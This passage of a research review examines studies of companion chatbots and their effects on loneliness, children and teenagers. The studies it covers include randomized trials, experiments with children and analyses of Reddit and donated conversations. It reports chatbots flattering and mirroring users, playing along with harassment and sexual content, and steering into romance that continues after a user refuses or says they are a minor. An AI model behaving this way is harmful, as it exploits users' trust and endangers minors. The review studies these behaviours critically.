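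By the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people. Their feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew during the trial, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions. That feeling declined in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so it isn't clear how it usually changes over time.

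Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless agreement raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. But a chatbot could plausibly cause harm this way even if people don't spend more time with it. If Rowan always takes the girl's side, a friend who says she should have revised more may start to seem unkind.

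In another experiment, the same team let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and asked which they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one valued its objectivity. This is stronger evidence that people like chatbots that mirror their opinions than the other experiments gave for mirroring their style, though the researchers again measured preference and not later use.

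### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

The best-known evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of studies led by Julian De Freitas, who also led the farewell experiments. In one study, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In another, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after their conversations. The main explanation was that they felt heard. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that a chatbot instructed to be empathetic did better than one that was merely helpful.

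A Canadian trial tested whether this relief accumulates. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, followed 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people are lonely and have a good chance of making friends. The researchers assigned each student to text a chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to 404 Media, the chatbot ran on a small OpenAI model instructed to be a "friendly, positive, and supportive AI friend", and students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was the chatbot or another student.

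Only the students with a human partner became less lonely. Those with the chatbot finished as lonely as those who kept the journal, PsyPost reports, although their mood did improve right after chatting. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), but students were more likely to respond with empathy when they were texting a person. The researchers suspect that people also need a chance to care for someone else. A simpler explanation is that another first-year student can offer to meet in person.

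This trial also provides some evidence on voluntary use. After the two weeks, students paired with a human stranger were the most likely to continue, followed by those with the chatbot, which always offered sympathy, and then those who wrote journals.

The largest trial found that chatbots made people lonelier. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they liked for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The sample totalled 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in the *Fortune* article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The people who had the conversations also became less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings, ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, although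 they rated the conversations as pleasant.

The paper's abstract calls the effects "consistently adverse" but does not give their size, and a trial this large can detect effects too small for anyone to notice. In its plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the team expected 8,000 people to finish and calculated that the trial would probably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If people's scores on a ten-point loneliness scale typically differ by two points, that is about a tenth of a point. The finding is important because it contradicts the claim that chatbots cure loneliness, but statistical significance alone does not show that thousands of French people became isolated.

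Participants also knew their instructions and reported their own compliance. People asked to confide in a chatbot every evening, and then questioned about loneliness, may conclude that they are lonely. This can't easily explain the extra dinners they ate alone, although they reported those themselves too.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, as a comparison, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the 14 days ended.

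Hardly any of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. 84% used it most often to get things done, and only 3% of topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If that explains the result, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier without expressing feelings, because it is a convenient alternative to asking someone, and removing emotional language from a companion app would not prevent this.

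This result is less certain than those of the bigger trials because about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but adjustment can't fully make up for missing participants. The effect did not depend on how much time people normally spent with AI, which is some evidence against the idea that chatbots cause loneliness by taking up people's time. People who had had an account for longer did benefit more.

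### Why the trials disagree

Separating short-term relief from lasting change resolves some of the disagreement between the studies. The one-week study found that people felt less lonely after conversations. The Canadian trial found that mood improved after conversations but loneliness had not decreased after two weeks, and Kirk and colleagues also found a brief lift in mood without any lasting gain. The remaining differences depend largely on what each trial compared.

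| Trial | Length | What people did | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Texted a supportive chatbot | A one-sentence journal | No difference |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks | Talked to Replika about anything | Word games | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Talked to a warm chatbot | A cold chatbot | No difference in social health |
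| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Talked to ChatGPT | No group without a chatbot | Slight fall, cause unclear |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Had daily personal conversations with AI | Carrying on as usual | Rise |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Gave up AI | Giving up AI for one day | Fall |

Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness they found might have come from the season or a holiday. Kirk and colleagues also gave everyone in their main trial a chatbot, so they can say whether warmth matters but not whether people would have been less lonely without a chatbot. A chatbot that is no better than a journal can still be worse than a person, though the fair comparison depends on what the user would otherwise do. A student on a campus full of strangers could realistically talk to other people, while the alternative for someone housebound may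 be an evening of television.

Smaller trials can reliably detect only larger effects. With n people in each of two groups, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. That difference is 0.06 for the French trial, with a planned 4,000 people in each group, 0.45 for the Replika trial, which had 78 people in its chatbot group at the end, and 0.40 for the Canadian trial, which had about 99 in each group. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start lowers these figures somewhat. The two smaller trials would still almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, so their null results are evidence against a large benefit or harm but are compatible with a slight rise in loneliness.

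The instructions participants received may explain the remaining differences in results. In three trials, researchers told people to talk about personal matters, and those people did slightly worse than the comparison group on at least one measure. They were lonelier in the French trial and in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and those who discussed their feelings in the British trial had worse emotional health. People who could talk to Replika about anything showed no such effect. The French team had anticipated that talking about one's concerns every day might encourage rumination, or going over problems without resolving them. Louis Fréget also suggested to Osmonbekov that a chatbot may reinforce grievances and leave people less inclined to call a friend.

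Ibrahim and colleagues found some evidence against the second idea. In their study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more. The first idea raises a problem for all three trials, because reflecting daily on one's worries might lower people's mood with or without a chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with people who answer the same personal questions in a diary of similar length. The Canadian students' journals, at one sentence a day, were too short for that comparison.

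People who choose to use companion chatbots don't follow a researcher's schedule, and may turn to them only when they need them. They may also use them for far longer than a month, which is why Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked adults for a year without assigning anyone a chatbot. Most of these trials also did not recruit especially vulnerable people. The Replika trial compared 31 participants with poorer mental health, lower self-esteem and more loneliness with 47 who were doing better, and the first group reported no greater effect on their relationships. With so few participants, the comparison could have missed a small or moderate difference.

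## Experiments with children and adolescents

The adult trial that came closest to testing teenagers was the Canadian one, whose participants were first-year university students. Experiments with people under 18 are usually much shorter. Most record what children think of a chatbot after a few minutes, and don't track how much they use it or how they are doing months later.

Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies in which children talked to a chatbot based on a language model. Most of the chatbots were educational, and most of the studies consisted of one session or a few. Twenty-one studies included twelve-year-olds, but few included seventeen-year-olds or children under six. In 20 studies, children formed some kind of social tie with the chatbot, treating it as anything from a teacher to a close friend. Jayathilake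 and Ma list human-like personas and supportive companionship among the causes of anthropomorphism, but their review relies largely on what researchers, parents and children reported.

### A bad day at school, in two styles

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared two chatbot styles using written conversations. They recruited 284 American parents, each with a child aged 11 to 15, and asked both parent and child to read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot. In each conversation, the student's group had ignored the student's ideas for a project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to raise this with the group. The researchers generated both texts with GPT-4.5, kept them almost equally long (175 and 179 words) and randomised their order.

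In the relational version, the chatbot tells the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, it never uses the word "I" and says, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". Afterwards, the adolescents chose the chatbot they would rather use, and the parents chose one for their child.

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
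|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out 27 adolescents who wanted to talk to neither chatbot and four who were unsure. If they are included, about 60% chose the relational chatbot, 12% chose the transparent one and nearly 10% rejected both. The parents were more cautious than their children, but most still chose the relational chatbot, especially when imagining a lonely or anxious child.

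The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

All the differences except the one in helpfulness were statistically significant. The gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), and it narrowly missed significance in a test that adjusted for different background characteristics. These results do not justify Kim and colleagues' conclusion that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, which would mean that a chatbot can be open about what it is without being less useful. The evidence for a difference in emotional closeness is much stronger. The paper does not list trust among the effects that remained after further adjustments.

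The two texts also differ in tone, not only in honesty. The relational chatbot sympathises, praises the student and promises support, while the transparent one cites research and describes what "many students" feel. Adolescents may have disliked this impersonal tone more than the reminder that AI has no feelings. Captain Rowan could tell the girl that he is a program and can't feel anything, and still say that failing a test after all that revision is rotten luck. The experiment didn't include a chatbot that was both honest and warm, so it can't show whether adolescents would mind one.

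The adolescents gave first impressions after reading a stranger's conversation, and no participant chatted with either chatbot. Those impressions may not last, since among adults the appeal of a warm chatbot shrank over a month of use. The experiment therefore shows what attracts 11- to 15-year-olds, but it did not measure engagement or test whether they are more susceptible than adults. Parents also rated both chatbots, but the paper analyses only the adolescents' ratings, and a parent choosing a chatbot for a child has different priorities from a child choosing a confidant.

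Kim, a psychologist, favours the transparent style as the default for young people unless social cues are really needed. Kim explained this on a podcast by Children and Screens, an American institute that studies digital media and child development, and added that some of the adolescents who preferred this style had called the other chatbot "too creepy" or said that it tried too hard.

### Who preferred the relational chatbot

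The same families filled in standard questionnaires on relationships and distress. On most of these, the average young person scores 50 and people typically differ by about 10 points. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 46.6 on family relationship quality, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. They were also more anxious (51.3 against 44.9) and more stressed (55.8 against 51.6). The group that preferred the relational chatbot had poorer relationships with other children than the group that liked both equally, but not significantly poorer than the group that preferred the transparent one.

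The link with social isolation was marginal. The paper gives its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance alone) as 0.050 in the text but 0.029 in a caption, and no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Parent-reported depressive symptoms showed no clear link.

Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but two-thirds of their sample preferred it, so it can't appeal mainly to troubled children. Those who chose it were close to the norm on family relationships and anxiety, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot were calmer than average. The differences between the groups are real enough to take seriously, though preference accounted for only about 5% of the variation in family relationships.

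The causes are also unclear. A tense home may make a sympathetic chatbot more attractive, as the social compensation hypothesis predicts. But adolescents who already confide in chatbots might have grown used to their sympathetic style and drifted away from their families. In this sample, 58% had used an AI companion app. The links with family relationships, peer relationships and anxiety remained after the team adjusted for this, but a yes-or-no question can't distinguish someone who tried Replika once from someone who talks to it every night.

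### Robots that admit to having no feelings

Researchers have tested transparency about a machine's limits in face-to-face interactions, though with robots and younger children. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Children who learned that the robot lacked emotions, self-consciousness and other human capacities saw it as less human-like and trusted it less than those who didn't, but felt just as close to it.

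A larger experiment did find an effect on closeness. In *Transparent robots* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2023), the robot itself told some of the 276 children, aged eight to ten, that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. These children felt less close to it and trusted it less. The researchers attribute both effects at least partly to reduced anthropomorphism, as Epley and colleagues' theory predicts.

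The wording of the disclosure seems to matter. The 2020 paper reports that in earlier research, telling children that a robot was a machine changed neither how human it seemed to them nor their relationship with it. A child may accept that something is a machine and still assume that it likes them. If this also applies to chatbots, a legally required disclosure that a chatbot is AI may achieve less than a statement that it has no feelings. But a child who hears the same reminder every evening might stop noticing it, and these experiments give no evidence about repeated reminders.

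Lower trust is an improvement only if children trusted the robot too much. Children do seem to consider a robot's abilities when deciding whether to trust it. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed children aged six to nine identical-looking robots and described them as having different abilities. On factual questions, children trusted a robot that could think and perceive more than one with social and emotional abilities. They showed no such preference on social matters. Children began to evaluate the robots differently between the ages of seven and eight, and the differences grew with age. A chatbot that claims to have feelings may therefore gain little credibility on factual subjects such as chemistry, but the effect could be different when it gives advice about friends.

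Age also affects whether children believe robots have feelings. In three studies with 415 children, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom found that children generally believed robots have a mental life, but older children were more inclined to deny that robots could have experiences. This supports the idea that younger children are more susceptible, at least to believing that robots have minds.

### Telling stories to a red panda

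In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) also recorded children's brain activity, because five- and six-year-olds often struggle to put their reactions into words. Twenty-three children made up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda running on GPT-4, and separately with a parent. The order varied, and in a final session they had both partners. The children wore a cap that used near-infrared light to track blood flow at the front of the brain, and 18 of them produced usable recordings.

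Afterwards, an interviewer asked whether Fluffo could, for example, see, understand or feel sad, with five questions for each kind of ability. On average, children said yes to 4.4 of the five questions about knowing and learning, 4.0 about perceiving and 3.6 about emotions. For their parents, the averages were between 4.6 and 5.0 for every kind of ability. Fluffo had greeted the children by name, asked follow-up questions and moved its face as it talked, but only two of them had used an AI chatbot before.

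Children who saw Fluffo as more human-like did not take more turns in the conversation and were no more likely to name it as their favourite partner. Few studies have tested whether anthropomorphism is associated with engagement in minors, and this one, with about 20 children, could have detected only a strong association.

Turn-taking may also be a poor measure of engagement here. Children exchanged turns with their parents more than four times as often as with Fluffo, but of the 19 who said which session they liked best, eight chose the one alone with Fluffo and only four chose the one alone with their parent. Fluffo told long stretches of story, and a researcher checked every reply before the child heard it, which probably slowed the exchange.

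The brain recordings are harder to interpret. The researchers looked at a region people use to think about other people's minds. When children were alone with Fluffo, this region was more active in those who believed Fluffo could see and hear. When a parent joined in, it was less active in the same children. Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent helps a child make sense of the chatbot.

However, the session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. The team also measured activity in each session against the average across all three. A child with a high figure for one session will therefore tend to have a low figure for another, so the two opposite correlations may partly reflect the same result.

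Children whose brains were more active when they were alone with Fluffo also reported being more scared. However, the average fear rating was only about 1.3 on a scale that went up to 4, and the interviewer asked about fear only after the last session. The experiment also had no plainer chatbot for comparison, so it can't show that Fluffo's human-like persona caused any of these reactions.

### Chatbots that treat depression

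The clearest reports of benefits for teenagers come from therapy chatbots. Woebot Health presented a trial with 13- to 17-year-olds who had sought care for depression or anxiety at a children's hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to four weeks with an app based on the company's chatbot, Woebot, or to an online group led by a clinician. Both used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to challenge unhelpful thoughts and change how they respond to problems. According to the trial's entry on Veeva, a clinical trials website, the group met for an hour a week, while the researchers encouraged app users to spend five to ten minutes a day, about the same total time.

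Woebot Health announced in *First Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Woebot to Clinician-Led Psychotherapy* that its app was "non-inferior" to the therapy at reducing depressive symptoms, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers considered acceptable. This is encouraging for families on a waiting list for treatment. But people usually seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve anyway, so without an untreated group the trial can't show how much either treatment helped. The company also had an obvious interest in the outcome.

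Woebot has a friendly manner, and its maker calls it a "relational agent". The trial did not compare it with a less friendly version, so the benefit may have come entirely from the therapy exercises. Personas can also be educational, as in one study in the review by Jayathilake and Ma, which used a chatbot that played Noel, a twelve-year-old with low vision, to help children develop empathy. Character chatbots don't have to aim for long conversations, but neither example shows that an open-ended virtual friend is good for teenagers.

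Reviews of mental health chatbots can contain less evidence on minors than they appear to. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* covers "adolescents and young adults", a group it describes as typically aged 15 to 39. Hawke, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, found only ten studies of people aged 11 to 24 in clinical settings, seven of which examined whether the chatbots were acceptable and practical to use. Park, Singh and Wisniewski (2025), in *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth*, warn that findings from adults may not apply to young people.

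Research on adults has the same imbalance. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, randomised trials are more common for therapy chatbots, while evidence on companions is more often observational or based on interviews. Researchers have therefore studied benefits best in therapy chatbots, which resemble Captain Rowan least.

### Why long trials with minors are scarce

Teenagers have taken part in trials of therapy chatbots, but long trials of companion chatbots are hard to find. This is probably partly because researchers can more easily justify to an ethics committee testing a chatbot they expect to relieve depression than giving thirteen-year-olds a companion chatbot for a year when they suspect it causes dependence.

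OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) requires applicants who want to study minors to explain how they will obtain informed consent and the young person's own agreement. Applicants must also explain how they will protect participants' privacy and respond if someone discloses harm or is in imminent danger.

Privacy and protection can conflict. In some of the studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children told a chatbot about family conflicts or even suicidal thoughts. Researchers need to know about such messages to help, so a person or a program has to monitor the conversations. Teenagers who know they are being monitored may hold back, and the trial would no longer test how they normally use a companion. Checking every reply, as the researchers did with Fluffo, is feasible for ten minutes but not for months of late-night conversations.

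Safety rules also exclude some of the people whom parents and legislators worry about most. MedPath's *Digital Therapeutic vs Psychoeducation for Management of Mild to Moderate Depression* describes a second Woebot trial, which enrolled 16- and 17-year-olds. The criteria listed on Veeva excluded anyone who had attempted suicide or had a plan to do so in the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but even a good result would be little evidence of how the chatbot affects teenagers in crisis. Requiring parental consent has a similar effect, because teenagers who get on badly with their parents, or hide the chatbot from them, are less likely to take part.

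A simple two-group trial would also need about 1,570 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found in adults. That is roughly 3,100 families, eleven times as many as Kim, Xie and Yang recruited for a 15-minute survey.

The ethical objection is weaker for teenagers who already use companions. Researchers could ask some of them to stop for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults, or to switch to a plainer version. A teenager who relies on a chatbot might take its loss badly, but this approach avoids introducing anyone to a product that may harm them. Companies could run such a trial most easily, since some already test changes on large numbers of users. They could turn off open-ended statements or emotional farewells for a random half of their teenage users and compare how the two groups fare.

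OpenAI's grants may produce some of the missing evidence. In September 2026 the company offered $5 million for research on 13- to 17-year-olds, up to $1 million per project, and it expects progress reports in early 2027. Its criteria include whether a project can produce trustworthy findings even if they are unfavourable to AI companies. However, OpenAI's experts and advisers choose the projects and may give preference to research involving ChatGPT. Every team must send OpenAI a final report, but the company only encourages teams to publish their findings.

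## Studies of real conversations and users' accounts

Most experiments with minors have lasted only minutes. To learn about months of ordinary use, researchers have collected conversations that users published or donated, and posts in which users describe their habits. This material is more realistic than an experiment because users chose what to talk about, but it is much less useful for estimating how common any behavior or experience is.

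### How companions follow a user's mood

The largest set of conversations comes from *Illusions of Intimacy*, whose latest version covers more than 17,000 chats that users posted on Reddit (an earlier version reported over 30,000). One model extracted the text from users' screenshots, and another scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions, including joy, love, sadness and anger.

To measure mirroring, the researchers compared how the user's and the chatbot's emotions rose and fell over a conversation. They then made the same comparison for users and chatbots from different conversations. Emotions in the real pairs tracked each other more closely than in the mismatched ones, by 0.74 standard deviations, so the chatbots were reacting to the person they were talking to.

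The researchers also checked whether the strongest emotion in each reply matched the strongest emotion in the message before it. All eight emotions matched more often than chance would predict, but the chatbots also often replied with a different emotion. The overall association was modest, at 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the user's emotion completely predicts the chatbot's. It rose to 0.23 for messages with a strong emotion.

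Chatbots mirrored positive emotions more strongly than negative ones. When a user expressed strong joy, the joy score of the next reply was 0.084 points above the chatbot's average for that conversation. The corresponding increases were 0.073 for love, 0.052 for sadness and 0.019 for anger. Replies to sad messages also tended to show more optimism and less joy.

The paper concludes that companions don't copy users' writing style, but its test of small words such as pronouns and articles shows only that matching doesn't increase when users become emotional. Brandt and Wang's experiment, in which imitating users' style didn't help win them over, may therefore reveal little about mirroring users' moods, which is what these companions do.

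The researchers didn't measure how close users felt to the chatbot or how long they kept using it, so these findings don't show that mirroring keeps people talking. The findings also don't show that companies designed the mirroring, because a language model that continues a sad scene will tend to write something sad anyway.

### When users bring up sex, violence or self-harm

An automatic moderation tool flagged harmful messages from users in 27% of the conversations. Harassment appeared in 13.5% of conversations, violence in 10.5%, sexual content in 7.9% and self-harm in 0.75%. The companions played along or flirted in 60–70% of their replies to sexual and violent messages and in 45% of their replies to harassment. They refused or deflected less than 10% of the time, although polite refusals rose to 12% in replies to messages about self-harm.

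These figures are rough because a language model classified the replies, and it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time. Role-play with characters from games and anime was one of the two main themes in the collection, and users who start a fight in role-play presumably want the character to fight back. Self-harm is more worrying, but only about 130 conversations contained it. A refusal isn't necessarily the right response, so the 12% doesn't measure how many of these users received any help.

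The researchers call the mirroring of negative or harmful feelings "emotional sycophancy" and warn that it could deepen distress or dependence. That is plausible, but testing it would require full conversation histories and some measure of how users were doing, which screenshots don't provide.

### What teenagers say they gain

Two studies from Drexel University examine what teenagers write about chatbots. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum by 291 users whom they identified as 13 to 17 years old. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before Character.AI restricted open-ended chat for minors. The larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour and colleagues, September 2026), draws 17,053 quotations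 from 3,930 posts about several chatbots. Both papers paraphrase the posts so that nobody can find the users by searching for their words.

Users' accounts often mention comfort. Teenagers in the larger study valued getting support immediately, without asking a parent's permission or waiting for an appointment. One teenager felt able to say things to a chatbot because no real person was there to judge. Among the 318 posts, 12.3% described Character.AI as a way of coping, 7.6% mentioned loneliness and 4.1% support for mental health, while only 3.1% mentioned creativity and 2.5% entertainment. Some teenagers had made characters to stand in for a missing or unkind parent.

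Namvarpour and colleagues infer that teenagers who rely too much on chatbots are more likely to have started using them for emotional reasons than for fun. But the study has no posts from teenagers who use chatbots without trouble, so it can't show whether those teenagers started for different reasons. Someone writing an anguished post about dependence is also more likely to mention loneliness than boredom.

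Other benefits depend on the chatbot playing a character. In the larger study, one user tried out different pronouns in a chat and realised that the gender assigned at birth didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then felt confident enough to confess to a crush. A third found it easier to describe panic through a scene in a story than to explain it directly. Neugnot-Cerioli lists this kind of rehearsal among the possible benefits, and a plain question-and-answer assistant would probably be less useful for it.

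The same qualities caused problems for other users. One wrote that the chatbot provided most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected the same effect in adults who used a sycophantic chatbot. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. This guilt affected the user's life away from the chatbot, although guilt did not explain why adults stayed with Jessie.

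### Sleep, schoolwork and attempts to stop

The team analysed the 318 posts using a common six-part model of behavioural addiction. In this model, an addictive activity dominates the person's thoughts, improves their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, conflicts with the rest of life, and draws them back after they quit. The team separately recorded why people tried to stop.

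| What the post described | Share of the 318 posts |
|---|---|
| Frustration at being unable to cut down | 18.9% |
| Attachment to a character | 13.5% |
| Putting Character.AI before everything else | 12.6% |
| Asking for advice on quitting | 11% |
| Losing relationships or becoming more isolated | 7.6% |
| Giving up hobbies | 5.0% |
| Quitting and then returning | 4.7% |

One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, nearly 13 hours a day, and another skipped classes to use the app. Several had repeatedly deleted the app and reinstalled it when they felt low. In the larger study, one user gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke, a problem that grades would not have revealed because the user did well in hard classes.

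The worst of these cases amount to emotional dependence. Other posts fit the addiction model less well. The most common form of withdrawal was being upset or frustrated by changes to the site (6.9%), which could happen to fans of any product. Only 1.6% of posts described still thinking about the characters after quitting. But one user in the larger study had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable, which is hard to explain as ordinary frustration with a product.

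The accounts also suggest what makes use rise or fall. One teenager used Character.AI only occasionally before becoming depressed, then used it every day. Another started after a breakup. In 5.7% of posts, use fell after the writer made friends, started a relationship or found other priorities. This pattern fits the social compensation hypothesis, although use that begins in unhappiness can still make a teenager lose sleep.

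Tighter filters also drove some users away. In 5.4% of the posts, users said they had stopped because the characters had become too censored or boring. One left when the filters blocked even hugs.

### Forgetting and unwanted romance

In experiments, giving a chatbot a memory has had little effect on how close people feel to it. Users' accounts suggest that losing a shared history affects people more. In the larger Drexel study, teenagers kept reminding characters of things the characters had forgotten. Some copied old conversations into new accounts to continue with the same character, and one tried to build a replacement for the site during an outage. A user described a character as dead after an update changed its personality.

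*Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Danisan, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 adults who used ChatGPT or Character.AI. They often experienced the chatbot's forgetting as a lack of recognition as well as a technical fault, particularly when the forgotten detail mattered to them. They then restored the lost context themselves. The student who gave up on InteLLA after it forgot a cat's name reacted differently, perhaps because they were less invested in the relationship.

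Repairing the effects of a character's forgetting takes time, so a forgetful character could lead an attached user to send more messages even as it annoys them. A company looking only at engagement might mistake the extra messages for enjoyment.

Vivid stories can also interfere with users' own memories. One person sometimes couldn't tell whether something they remembered had happened in real life or in a chat. Others noticed their personalities becoming more like the personas they played, and one of them was uncomfortable with how far this had gone.

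About a fifth of the posts in the larger study (801 of 3,930) contained complaints or comments about characters falling back on romantic, sexual or gendered behaviour. Users reported that characters they had set up as parents or comforters became sexual. Some characters carried on after the user refused or said they were under age. Others ignored the sexual orientation or gender the user had specified. Some users edited the chatbot's messages to restore the story they wanted.

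These reports suggest that chatbots sometimes introduce romance without being asked, but they don't establish why. As with manipulative farewells, the cause could be training for engagement or the character's description, but the model may also have learned the pattern from romantic fiction. Namvarpour and colleagues worry that a character who ignores a refusal teaches teenagers that consent is negotiable. Their evidence shows that such exchanges occur, but not what teenagers learn from them.

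### Who ends up in the data

Dependence features prominently in both Drexel studies partly because of how the team found the posts. For the smaller study, the team searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "quit" and "unhealthy". For the larger one, it gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, then told a language model to prioritise quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping. This is a reasonable way to study overreliance, but the percentages apply only to the selected posts, not to teenage users in general.

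A random sample of posts would have a similar problem, because people with a problem have more reason to write. Suppose that 5% of teenage users are dependent and that they are ten times as likely as the others to post. The share of dependent users among those who post would then be

(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34

About a third of the posters would be dependent, nearly seven times the true rate. Screenshots have the same bias because people tend to share funny, shocking or touching conversations. *Illusions of Intimacy* acknowledges that its collection probably overrepresents sensational exchanges.

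The users' ages are uncertain too. In both Drexel studies, a language model labelled posts as teenage using clues such as stated ages or mentions of parents and exams. In a test of 1,000 posts for the larger study, 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage were correct, but it missed 26% of the teenage posts. Nobody verified the posters' real ages. *Illusions of Intimacy* says that many of its conversations come from younger and more vulnerable users, but its age scores describe whole forums, not individual users.

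Finally, these studies have no comparison group. If the girl stays up until 2 a.m. talking to Captain Rowan, she might otherwise have gone to sleep, or she might have stayed up watching videos. Her account can show that she is tired and blames the chatbot, but not how she would have been without it.

### Donated conversations

Some researchers ask users to donate their chat histories, which gives them whole conversations instead of highlights. Donors are also a selected group, but the bias may run in the opposite direction. *The Rise of AI Companions* compared the 237 Character.AI users who donated their histories with the participants who didn't. Each additional point on its measure of how intensively people used chatbots was associated with 43% lower odds of donating, and each point on its measure of self-disclosure with 46% higher odds. The donated chats therefore probably underrepresent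 the heaviest users and overrepresent people who confide. Donors could also remove sensitive passages before sending their histories.

Recruiting participants can be difficult. When Danisan contacted more than 30 very active members of a Character.AI forum, one of them posted the message and asked whether it was a scam. The post received over 660 upvotes within a day.

Donated conversations from minors are especially scarce. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on 344 conversations from 11 young people, recruited either as 13- to 17-year-olds with a parent's consent or as young adults. It also analyses 30,305 Reddit posts and comments and 153 incident reports. One kind of risk, the exploitation of young people's developmental vulnerability, appeared only in the donated conversations. Public posts may therefore miss harms that teenagers don't recognise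 or don't want to discuss, while exaggerating how common the more obvious ones are.

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 Character.AI conversations from 11 people aged 13 to 21. In 26 interviews, the researchers showed excerpts to parents and child-development experts, because full conversations could take up to 40 minutes to read. The interviews are a good way to learn what worries adults, but they don't measure what happened to the young people.

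The donated conversations also show that people often use Character.AI for fiction. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 conversations and removed those that were very short or consisted of role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. It kept 47 of the 57 from Replika but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI. Role-play makes mirroring harder to measure, because an angry message may express the feelings of the character the user is playing rather than the user's own.

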